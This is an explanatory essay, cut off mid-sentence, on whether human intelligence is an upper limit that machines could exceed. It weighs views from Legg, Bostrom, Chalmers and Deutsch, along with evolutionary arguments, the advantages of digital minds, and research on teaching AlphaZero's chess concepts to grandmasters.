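# Is human intelligence the upper limit, and can computers go higher?

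## What the question asks

Human intelligence is the capacity that lets people learn, reason, plan and solve problems over a very wide range of subjects. Whether anything could be more intelligent than people is a question for philosophy as much as for computer science. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), asked in its podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), "is human intelligence going to be the upper limit of what's possible?" His answer was "absolutely not". Others disagree, and some think the question has no answer because nobody has given it a clear meaning.

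The question is difficult partly because it contains three separate questions. One is whether anything could be more intelligent than humans, such as a creature on another planet, a person with an altered brain, or a machine. A narrower question is whether computers can support more intelligence than brains can. Someone might accept that better minds are possible but deny that a computer could be one, because they believe brains do something no computation can reproduce. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions one idea that could support this view, Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could calculate.

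The remaining question is whether a system that improves step by step could reach intelligence above the human level. Something can be possible even if no series of small improvements leads to it. A good safe has a combination that opens it, but nobody finds it by turning one dial at a time and keeping the turns that help, because no turn helps until all of them are right. So even if intelligence above the human level is possible, step-by-step improvement might not reach it. If the answer to the broadest question is no, the answer to the other two is also no.

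All three concern what is possible in principle, meaning what physics and mathematics allow given enough time and skill, rather than what will happen soon. A journey to the Moon was possible in principle in 1700. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. If his forecast fails, that will not change whether such a machine is possible. Similarly, Legg guessed in the podcast that machines would match typical human cognition in about two years. He could be wrong by decades about that and still be right about the upper limit.

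"In principle" also differs from "with today's methods". Today's methods train a large model on an enormous quantity of mostly human-made data, refine it, and let it use extra computation to reason before it answers. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least counting large groups of AI systems working together. But they say it is unclear whether today's methods are enough to match a typical human in all areas, let alone go far beyond. These judgments are compatible because other methods might still succeed if today's reached their limit.

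Intelligence above the human level could still have a limit. A ceiling is a level of intelligence that no system, or no system of a given kind, can exceed, and there may well be one far above the human level. Genewein and colleagues argue that a machine far more intelligent than people would still be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because signals could not travel faster than light, experiments on living things would still take time, and some mathematical problems would still be impossible for any computer to solve.

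### What "more intelligent" can mean

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), points out that a better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence along roughly these lines.

Speed superintelligence is the same thinking done much faster. Bostrom's example, reproduced in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is an emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It would read a book in seconds and could finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that speed contain about four and a half years of thought. The outside world would seem nearly frozen. Bostrom says a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, though from table height it would take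 a little over one. Such a mind could be limited to thoughts that an ordinary person could have, given enough years.

Collective superintelligence comes from many minds working together. Companies do this on a smaller scale. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* points out that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work divides into pieces that one person can handle. But Bostrom reserves the term for something far more powerful than any existing group. His example is an imaginary planet, MegaEarth, with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at the same time.

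Quality superintelligence is thinking that is better in kind, which adding more workers does not always produce. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists trying to be the first to invent general relativity would probably fail, although Einstein succeeded. That example compares humans with other humans, and Bostrom has in mind a larger gap, like the one between other animals and us. A chimpanzee with ten thousand times as long to think would presumably not arrive at general relativity either. A quality superintelligence would compare to us somewhat as we compare to chimpanzees, and could do intellectual work that humans, in practice, cannot do at all.

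These forms are less distinct than their labels suggest. *Superintelligence 5* treats the collective form more as a means of being faster or better than as a separate way of being intelligent. Bostrom argues that any of the three could in time build the others, so a mind that was only fast might spend centuries of subjective time designing one of higher quality. The distinction still matters a good deal for the question of limits, because speed is the least disputed of the three, while people disagree about quality. Someone can accept that a machine might think a million times faster than a human and still deny that it could ever understand something a human could not.

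### More intelligent than whom

The comparison also needs a human standard. If the standard is a typical person, the broadest question is trivial, since some humans are already more intelligent than that. The best person in each field is a harder standard. Humanity as a whole, with its libraries, instruments and division of labour, is harder still. A machine might be better at physics than any living person and still be well behind what physicists can do collectively.

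The usual terms refer to different standards. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined relative to the typical person. Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for a machine that covers the whole range of human cognition, including devising new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, use AGI in the weaker sense of roughly the median human's level on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks, since current systems are. A system falls short of AGI because of the ordinary tasks it cannot do. "Human level" likewise refers to a typical adult, unless the writer specifies the best humans or groups of humans.

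Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Their definition excludes systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Legg concedes that every definition he has tried has had some significant problem.

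A difficulty with any definition of this kind is that the human standard rises as technology improves, because people can do more with better tools, textbooks and schooling. In the extreme case, humans could do anything a superintelligence could, because they could build one and give it the task. On that reading, nothing could count as more capable than humanity with its tools, and the answer to the question would depend only on how the terms were defined.

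Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the human side of the comparison. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture of 2010. Because the date is fixed, better computers for the experts no longer raise the standard. A superintelligence must reliably outperform such groups, and do so in less time, say a tenth or less. The experts' effort comes to hundreds of thousands of person-years, which Genewein and colleagues judge too little to build a superintelligence first and have it do the work. The year is somewhat arbitrary, and nobody will ever run the contest, so any verdict has to rest on an estimate of what the experts would have achieved.

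They also consider a definition that needs no date, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They prefer the definition based on experts. The alternative might set the bar much higher, since people may be able to add something useful to very advanced systems for a long time. It could also mislead people into thinking humans are obsolete, when it would still take humans to get the results they find worthwhile from the machine.

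### A ladder or a landscape

Most discussions of the upper limit rely on one of two pictures of intelligence. The more familiar one is a ladder, where every mind has a rung and a higher rung means more intelligence. The mouse is below the chimpanzee, and the chimpanzee is below the human. The question is then whether there are rungs above ours. Existing machines fit the ladder awkwardly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that narrow AI ranks below humans on such a scale even when it beats them at its own task, because it can do only that task or a few like it.

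The other picture is a landscape with many hills. The technology writer Kevin Kelly borrowed it from evolutionary biology in The Technium's *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*. Each point in the landscape is a possible design of mind, and its height is how capable that design is. Designs that differ only slightly lie side by side. Humans may be at the top of a hill or partway up one, and ours is not necessarily the highest hill.

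Suppose a cook improves a stew by changing one small thing at a time, and keeps a change only if the dish tastes better. This method is called hill climbing. Eventually no single change helps, and the stew has reached a local peak, a design that no small change improves although better designs exist. There might be a curry that everyone would prefer, but reaching it would take eight changes, and after only four the dish would be worse than the stew. The cook never reaches the curry because he or she never accepts a worse dish. The global peak is the best dish of all. There might not be one, since dishes could keep getting better without limit, or two dishes could be so different that nobody could say which is better.

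A landscape of minds instead of dishes separates the three questions more clearly than a ladder does. Is there any ground higher than ours? Is some of it open to computers but not to brains? Could a system taking small steps reach it, or does a valley lie in between? Kelly thinks we don't know the shape of this landscape, which may be smooth or very rough.

Comparing levels of intelligence requires a way to measure it. One candidate is the Legg-Hutter score, a weighted average of a system's success over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Not everyone accepts that any single number could measure intelligence, and without one it is hard to say what "higher" means when systems are good at different things.

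### Four answers

Legg and Bostrom hold that humans are far below the limit. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, likewise holds that human brains are far from the limits of physical possibility and that machines could get near those limits.

The physicist David Deutsch holds that humans and machines can understand the same things. He calls people "universal explainers" because they can come to understand anything that can be explained. In his view, a machine could therefore surpass them in speed and memory but not in what it can understand.

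The AI researcher François Chollet, like ARC Prize, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and he thinks this efficiency has an upper limit. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, his critic Towell quotes him as saying that raising intelligence is less like making a tower taller than like making a ball rounder. Towell takes him to mean that human intelligence is already close to that limit.

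In an essay on AI, Kelly (2017) rejects the scale on which the other answers depend. He says there is no scientific evidence that a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus can be ranked by intelligence on a single scale, and he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

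## The view that human intelligence is far below the limit

The modern form of this view goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This standard, which compares the machine with the cleverest individual in every field, is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It is lower than the standard Genewein and colleagues set, because a machine might outperform every individual and still do worse than a large, well-run group of experts.

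Good argued from this definition that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But the definition doesn't show that such a machine can exist. Good thought that designing one would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He also remarked, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people were more imaginative.

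### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest stops intelligent beings from using their abilities. The argument is therefore about what such beings are able to build.

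Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws, so if engineers can simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the simulation will be about as intelligent as a person. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan should be able to produce it too.

Some critics, including Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, think no computation can reproduce what human minds do. Chalmers disagrees, and adds that his argument doesn't need the machine to be a computer. If brains rely on unusual quantum processes, engineers could build devices that use them too. This reply defends the claim that something could be more intelligent than humans, but not the narrower claim that a computer could be. Other critics, such as John Searle, hold that a simulated brain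 might have no mind. Chalmers answers that only behaviour counts as intelligence in his argument. He concedes that someone who believes a nonphysical mind acts on the brain can still reject the premise. He thinks there is little evidence for such a mind, but doesn't consider the matter settled.

The second premise matters most for the upper limit, because someone could accept that machines will equal human intelligence but deny that they will exceed it. Chalmers supports it with the idea of an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't extendible beyond a certain point either, because a more exact copy of a brain would be no more intelligent. Learning algorithms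 and artificial evolution probably are extendible, as is ordinary programming, since almost every program ever written has had room for improvement. Even if the first AI were an emulated brain, Chalmers expects that it would help people find an extendible method.

A critic could reject this premise in three ways, none of which Chalmers finds very plausible in advance. The first is to hold that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be. The second, more modest, is to say that humans are at a local peak, with no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. The third is to say that better minds are possible, but our ability to build minds runs out at exactly our own level. Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but he sees little reason to think human cognition is close to those limits, and he says it would be surprising if evolution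 had recently happened to reach one. He thinks the space of possible minds has so many dimensions that there is probably some way up from a local peak. Designers can also jump to a promising region they see at a distance, though he allows that some regions might be out of reach.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. The first machine is the same in both cases, so we can learn little from it about which case we are in. Chalmers considers diminishing returns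 perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He still finds proportionality plausible, partly because small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Turing helped to give us the computer, while an average person designs nothing comparable.

These percentages depend on the assumption that intelligence can be measured. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk, and complained in a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers defines them in the written version, but only by comparison with humans and mice, and he assumes that a suitable measure of intelligence exists.

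Chalmers then restates the argument without that assumption. He replaces intelligence with a specific ability, G, such as programming, that makes its possessor better at building systems with still more G. The argument then requires only that people can build something with more G than they have, and that some other ability they care about, H, rises with G. This version should satisfy people who don't believe in a single scale of intelligence, but it requires separate evidence for every H. Programming ability might increase enormously and raise scientific ability too, without increasing wisdom. Chalmers says the extent to which such abilities rise together is an open question.

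### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's remark that it would be surprising to find ourselves at the limit relies on a view about how humans became intelligent. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (quoted on organism.earth) that humans are far from the smartest possible biological species, and are probably closer to "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argued that we hold that position because we got there first, not because we are the species best suited to it.

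If intelligence rose slowly among our ancestors, and a technological civilization requires some minimum amount of it, then humans had probably not had time to evolve far beyond that minimum by the time they invented computers. Once a species reaches the minimum, it learns to farm, write and build much faster than its genes can change. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of a mutation that increases fitness by 0.1 per cent, which takes 9,200 generations to spread from one in ten thousand of the population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, whereas farming is only about 12,000 years old.

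Others make the same point about design. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, describes humans as a young species and holds that evolution has only begun to explore the possible designs for general minds. AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* calls humans "just the first generally intelligent system that worked". First versions are seldom the best; the first aeroplane, for example, was much slower than later ones.

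Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, offers some evidence that gains in intelligence were not getting much harder for evolution to make. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If intelligence were approaching a limit, one would expect the later steps to take far longer. Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". He also describes the opposite case, in which each further gain requires exponentially more computing power and progress eventually stops, and he admits that nobody understands the range of possible thinking methods well.

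Bostrom's version also assumes that civilization began as soon as our ancestors were intelligent enough. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks how much the date of civilization depended on intelligence rather than other things. One reason to doubt the assumption is that people in the Americas invented farming independently, after the sea covered the Bering land bridge around 11,000 BCE and cut them off from Asia. Either both populations separately reached the minimum intelligence needed at about the same time, or their common ancestors had already reached it and something else, such as the end of the ice age, determined when farming began. The second explanation is more likely, because the first requires a coincidence. If it is right, humans passed the minimum some time ago and may not be the stupidest species that could have developed civilization. Bostrom's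 conclusion still holds fairly well, since even tens of thousands of years is a short time for evolution.

A larger gap in the argument is that it covers only how far we are from the minimum intelligence a civilization requires, not how far we are from the maximum possible. If the maximum were only slightly above that minimum, the first species to build a civilization would be close to both. The argument does undermine one reason for thinking that we are near the maximum, which is that evolution has had plenty of time to perfect us.

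### Why evolution leaves room for improvement

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, ask when doctors could hope to improve a healthy human body, given how often attempts to repair a sick one go wrong. Their test, the "evolutionary optimality challenge", is to ask why we have not already evolved a proposed improvement. If there is no good answer, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

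Some of the evolutionary trade-offs that limited the human brain have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns it accounts for 60 per cent of metabolism. That much energy was hard to supply when food was scarce. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, and it could not widen much without making it harder to walk upright. Today most people in rich countries have plenty of food, and surgeons can perform caesareans, so the benefits of a larger or more active brain might now outweigh the drawbacks. A computer avoids these trade-offs. MIRI observes that an AI can sometimes be given ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

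In other cases evolution could not have produced the improvement, or has not had time to. Bostrom and colleagues think it could probably never have made fast silicon chips to assist our neurons, even if they would have been useful. Evolution can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even if a larger change would help. We might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so evolution may be unable to remove it gradually.

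The remaining answer is that evolution's standard differs from ours. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but people value other things, which is why contraception can be an improvement for us. Bostrom and Sandberg compare people who alter what evolution produced to a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could turn one into a device for collecting rain. Evolution did not select directly for skill at physics, which is one of the things we might want from a mind.

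All three answers apply to intelligence, so it would be remarkable if the human brain were the best possible brain. But Bostrom and colleagues add that evolution's inability to use a particular means explains a human limitation only if evolution also couldn't have achieved the same effect by another means. Evolution couldn't make chips, which explains why we don't think at the speed of chips, but not why we lack a better method of learning, if neurons could have carried one out. They also warn that evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers cannot do with the latest technology.

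### What a digital mind would gain

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. The last column of this table, which relates the advantages to Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, is not part of their list.

| Advantage | What it allows | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
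| Internal processing speed | More steps of reasoning in the same time, or many lines of thought at once | Speed, and perhaps better thinking |
| Working memory and memorization | Keeping far more material in view, and remembering large parts of the internet | Perhaps better thinking |
| Moving between machines | Switching to a more powerful or efficient computer, possibly while running | Nothing by itself, but access to more speed |
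| Exact copying | Duplicating a system along with everything it has learned | Numbers |
| Sharing experience | Letting many copies learn from what each of them has done | Numbers, and faster learning |

Humans have no close equivalent to the way AI systems can be copied and share what they learn. Every human expert starts from nothing, spends decades learning, and can pass on only what they can explain or demonstrate. Given enough computers, a trained AI system can be running in a million places by tomorrow, and identical copies can share what they learn by pooling the numerical adjustments that learning produces. However, Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a record of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to make them.

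The strongest case for a difference in the kind of thinking a system can do is greater memory. A system that could hold a whole field's literature in memory at once might notice that two obscure results contradict each other, even if no living person has read both. A team of people with good notes might eventually notice it too. More processing can make an answer better as well as faster, because it leaves time to check the reasoning and try alternatives.

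Fast communication may also have disadvantages. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep ideas partly because they communicate slowly. We can take in and pass on very little, so we have to compress what we know into abstractions. A machine that exchanges data quickly might never need to do this. Training on human writing seems to give machines many of our abstractions anyway, but Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether this solves the problem.

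They judge that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, "at least" for collectives of AI systems. The table helps to explain that qualification, because copying and sharing are advantages only a group can have. They expect the level AI reaches to depend on diminishing returns, or on hard limits to the growth of computing power and efficiency, and not on anything special about the human level.

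Legg also argued from hardware when he said on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. He said a data centre exceeds a brain by a factor of at least a million in energy use, size, signal frequency and signal speed. Humans can't outrun a dragster, lift more than a crane or see further than the Hubble telescope, he said, and he expects machines to surpass people in cognition too. He thinks they already have in stored knowledge, and that reasoning will follow. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that some tasks may be so hard to compute that even a superintelligence would not do them much better than people.

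### Objections and replies

Much of the case for this view is that nobody knows of a reason for a limit near the human level. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* finds "no discernible principle" that would prevent an AI more intelligent than anyone alive. This is a claim about prior probability (how likely something is before we have direct evidence), not a proof. Perpetual-motion machines were impossible even before the nineteenth century, when few people could have named the principle that rules them out.

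There is still some prior reason to think that human intelligence is far below the limit. Food, the size of the pelvis and a shortage of time held back the growth of the human brain. None of these has any obvious connection with the highest intelligence that physics allows, so it would be a coincidence if they had stopped us just at that limit. However, evolution does sometimes reach a physical limit. A rod cell in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Proponents of the view can reply that eyes have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, while the kind of reasoning that people use in science is very recent.

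The comparison with cranes and aircraft is weaker. Engineers can increase strength and speed by adding material or power, and the comparison works only if intelligence is similar. Some abilities have a maximum. A child who has learned to play noughts and crosses perfectly will never lose, and no machine can play it better. If understanding has a maximum too, humans might already have reached it. MIRI replies with the example of Go, in which a program called AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best professionals after teaching itself for three days. This shows that human experts can be well below the limit even in something they have studied intensively, though Go is a single game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

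The most serious difficulty is that most of the listed advantages concern equipment. Chalmers explicitly assumes that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, so by his standard several rows of the table would not count towards AI+. Legg's comparison has the same weakness. The data centres he described already existed, yet he said that the AI systems of the time were still worse than typical people at learning new skills over an extended period. His prediction depends on continued improvement in our understanding of how to build intelligent systems.

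People who hold this view reply that the difference between equipment and quality of thought may matter less than it seems. Chalmers argues that a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. In humans, too, equipment and quality of thought are not entirely separate. Bostrom and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability, so size statistically accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation in ability between people.

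The other reply is that machines could improve in more than equipment. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, includes two advantages that are missing from the table. Human beings form beliefs and pursue goals far from optimally, and designers could build machines that do both better. People also have almost no access to their own methods of thinking, whereas a machine's designers, or the machine itself, could change its methods directly. Both advantages would improve the quality of thought. But they are possibilities that follow from how software works, and neither shows how much better than ours a method of thinking could be.

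## The view that humans and machines can understand the same things

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks that a person with the right equipment could understand any explanation that a machine or an alien could, whatever its method of thinking. If he is right, speed and collective superintelligence are possible, but what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence is not.

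Deutsch makes the case at length in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He gave a shorter version when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *David Deutsch*, asked him why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. In steps, the argument is:

1. The brain is a universal computer. Apart from limits of speed and memory, it can run any program that any computer can run.
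2. So another mind's hardware can be better than a brain only by being faster or having more memory.
3. People can add speed and memory from outside, using the same technology as the other mind.
4. So a suitably equipped person could run any program that the other mind runs.
5. People are universal explainers, able to come to understand anything that has an explanation.
6. So no mind can grasp an explanation that a suitably equipped person could not.

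The claim about universal computers comes from an established theory. The claim about universal explainers is Deutsch's own, and the conclusion depends on it.

### Universal computers

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. A machine with one table might add numbers, and a machine with another might sort lists. Turing showed that a single machine, U, can do the work of all the others. Given a description p of any machine M, followed by any input x, U uses the description to produce whatever M would have produced from x, so U(p, x) = M(x). Computer scientists call a device that can do this universal, or Turing-complete.

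Phones and laptops are universal in this sense, except that their memory is finite. A phone can therefore run the games of a 1990s console by imitating the console. With enough added memory, the console could imitate the phone too, but each screen would take a very long time to appear. Deutsch extended the idea to physics with the principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. The principle covers brains, including those of any aliens, because they are physical. Anyone who agrees with Penrose that the brain may depend on physics no computer can calculate will reject the argument at this point.

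People can follow Turing's rules with pencil and paper, so they are universal too, within limits. Deutsch told Patel that we can't have every possible conversation, because we die. We also couldn't solve every case of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. But he says all such limits are limits of speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use that technology to make our own thinking just as fast.

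### From running programs to understanding

A laptop is a universal computer, but it understands nothing. A universal explainer must therefore need something more than Turing's kind of universality, and Deutsch says it needs the right program. He thinks the program is also the main difference between us and apes. He guesses that an ape's brain could hold a human mind if someone could make intricate enough changes to its neurons.

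But if better software separates people from apes, even better software might separate something else from people. Deutsch replies that the ability to explain is all or nothing. In his book, he compares it to number systems. Some run out of symbols, but the decimal system can write every whole number, so no other system can write one that it can't. Similarly, Deutsch thinks a mind that can create and criticise explanations at all can reach any explanation.

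Deutsch described this freedom in *The Deutsch Files III*, an interview with the investor Naval (2024). Evolution can produce a wing only through a long series of animals that all survive. An engineer can suggest a new kind of tailplane in one sentence, and a colleague can criticise it without building a series of aeroplanes that won't fly. Deutsch said that explanations can cross gaps that small steps can't.

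This shows that thought can reach things that evolution can't, but not that it can reach everything. The decimal system can represent every whole number, but it can't represent the square root of two in full. We can say that it covers the whole numbers because we know what the whole numbers are, but nobody has a list of all possible explanations to check human thought against. There might also be limited explainers, which can create many explanations but not all of them. Patel raised this with the example of a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. If the cat has a limited form of creativity, humans might have a larger but still limited form. Deutsch replied that the cat has no creativity, only a very sophisticated program in its genes that also happens to work on door handles. That may be true of cats, but it leaves open whether limited creativity is possible.

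Differences between people also seem hard to reconcile with an all-or-nothing ability. Patel pointed out that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, meaning they could not do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that even they could learn quantum computing, unless they had brain damage. In his view, they lack knowledge, much of it cultural, and perhaps the wish to acquire it. He has a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it.

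Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond, without noticing, to some trait that the twins share. Nobody has identified such a trait, and an unknown cause could explain almost any result, a fault Deutsch criticises in other people's explanations. Still, the twin studies don't refute him, because IQ tests measure how well people solve problems in an hour or so, not what they could come to understand with unlimited time and good teaching.

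### Truths that might be closed to us

A mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can't produce the concepts needed to understand it, however long it thinks. The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term in the 1980s, when he argued that the link between brain and consciousness may be closed to us. His more recent *Limits of Intelligence* uses the example of a bat. We could learn everything about a bat's brain and still not know what echolocation feels like to the bat, however cleverly we thought about it.

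According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees holds a more general version of the idea. In Rees's view, just as people can comprehend quantum mechanics and apes can't, aliens might comprehend something beyond quantum mechanics that we can't. Their brains would have hardware adapted to concepts that our brains aren't equipped for, so extra memory and speed wouldn't help us.

Deutsch answers that any specialised hardware must be a computer. For example, the part of a brain that handles mathematical insight communicates with the rest through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial part that worked out which signals to send could do the same job, and a person born without the natural part would gain the ability from the artificial one. McGinn similarly concedes that someone given a bat's experiences of echolocation would know what they are like. On this account, a mind that can't grasp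 a truth now could still grasp it after being changed.

Deutsch also told Patel that anyone who says something is beyond human understanding should explain why, because without an explanation they could say the same about anything. Mathematicians do have such an explanation for undecidable questions, which no general procedure can settle. But even these wouldn't make nature incomprehensible. If a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists would write it as f(x) and study its properties. They would still understand the law, though they couldn't make some predictions from it.

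The demand for a reason is fair when someone claims that humans can't understand a particular subject. It is a weaker objection to Rees, whose argument requires only that such a subject might exist. An ape couldn't explain why apes can't understand quantum mechanics, and if we were in a similar position, we probably couldn't say what we were missing either.

Cognitive closure doesn't imply that much better minds exist, because some truths might be closed to every mind. McGinn himself thinks humans are close to the top. He argues that reality is like checkers, in that once you know the truth about it there is nothing left to be intelligent about, and he guesses that we are nine tenths of the way there. He doubts that even godlike aliens would be much better than us at logic, arithmetic or chess. But computers have been better at chess than the best humans since the 1990s. People had known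 all the rules for centuries, but knowing the rules of a game, or of logic, is very different from knowing everything that follows from them.

### What extra equipment can do

Turing's universal machine has an endless tape, but a brain's memory is finite. Strictly speaking, no brain is universal, and a brain could not understand an explanation too large to fit in its memory. Nobody can wipe a brain and load a new program into it, so some of our ways of thinking may also be fixed.

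Deutsch can reply that he has already made an exception for memory, that every machine is finite too, and that people have been adding to their memories since they invented writing. These points are correct, but they change the claim from one about people to one about people with equipment. A library holds more than anyone can remember, but a reader can still think about only a little of it at a time. People usually get around this by grouping details into larger units. No engineer thinks about billions of transistors at once, because it is enough to know how transistors make up circuits and how circuits make up a processor. This method works for anything that divides into levels. If an explanation had a million parts that made sense only when considered together, notes wouldn't be enough for a person to understand it.

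Running a program is also different from understanding what it does. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, passes each position through a neural network that performs more than a billion multiplications. Someone who had never heard of chess could do this arithmetic by hand, given several centuries for each position. They would produce a strong move without knowing why it was strong, or even that it was a move in a game. So step 6 of the argument doesn't follow from step 4, the claim that a person could run any program, without the separate claim about universal explainers.

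Deutsch could reasonably reply that AlphaZero has no explanation of the move either. It has an enormous set of numbers that reliably produce good moves, and merely having those numbers doesn't make any mind understand more than we do. But this reply could make his view true by definition, because if something counts as an explanation only when a human can follow it, humans can follow every explanation. To avoid this, he needs a test for explanations that doesn't depend on whether people understand them.

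Perhaps the person could make the program part of their own mind rather than just work through it by hand. Deutsch's book attributes to Einstein the remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." In that case Einstein clearly does the understanding, because the pencil stores the intermediate results and he can think about the important ones afterwards without it. But if the added device is a million times larger than the brain and produces the insights itself, we might say that the device, rather than its owner, does the understanding.

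Deutsch can point out that a child's brain changes a great deal on the way to adulthood, and we still say that the same person came to understand algebra. We could say the same of someone if the equipment became part of their thinking just as gradually. But by Deutsch's own account, an ape with enough changes to its neurons could have a fully human intellect, so if any amount of alteration is allowed, apes can understand everything too. He would reply that the ape needs someone to give it a new program, whereas people can reach that understanding by learning with the one they have. The argument then depends on whether human software really is universal, which the facts about hardware can't settle.

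Even if machines and people differ only in speed, the difference could be very large. If a mind thought a million times faster than a person, a problem that took it a week would take the person 19,000 years. Patel doubted that anyone could easily speed up a human brain to match. Neurons are slow, so doing so would probably mean replacing them, and in practice people might never keep up.

This doesn't refute Deutsch's claim, which is about what people could understand in principle. The claim also gains some support because learning an idea takes much less time than discovering it. Einstein worked for years to find general relativity, and a physics student can now learn it in a term or two. A slow mind might therefore understand discoveries it could never have made, if the faster mind was willing to teach.

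### What people have learned from superhuman programs

Researchers have begun to test whether such teaching works. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title.

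AlphaZero's network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list, v, in which most of the numbers are zero. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives v·z, a measure of how strongly the position shows the concept. AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible lines of play. For each candidate concept, the researchers compared the line it chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

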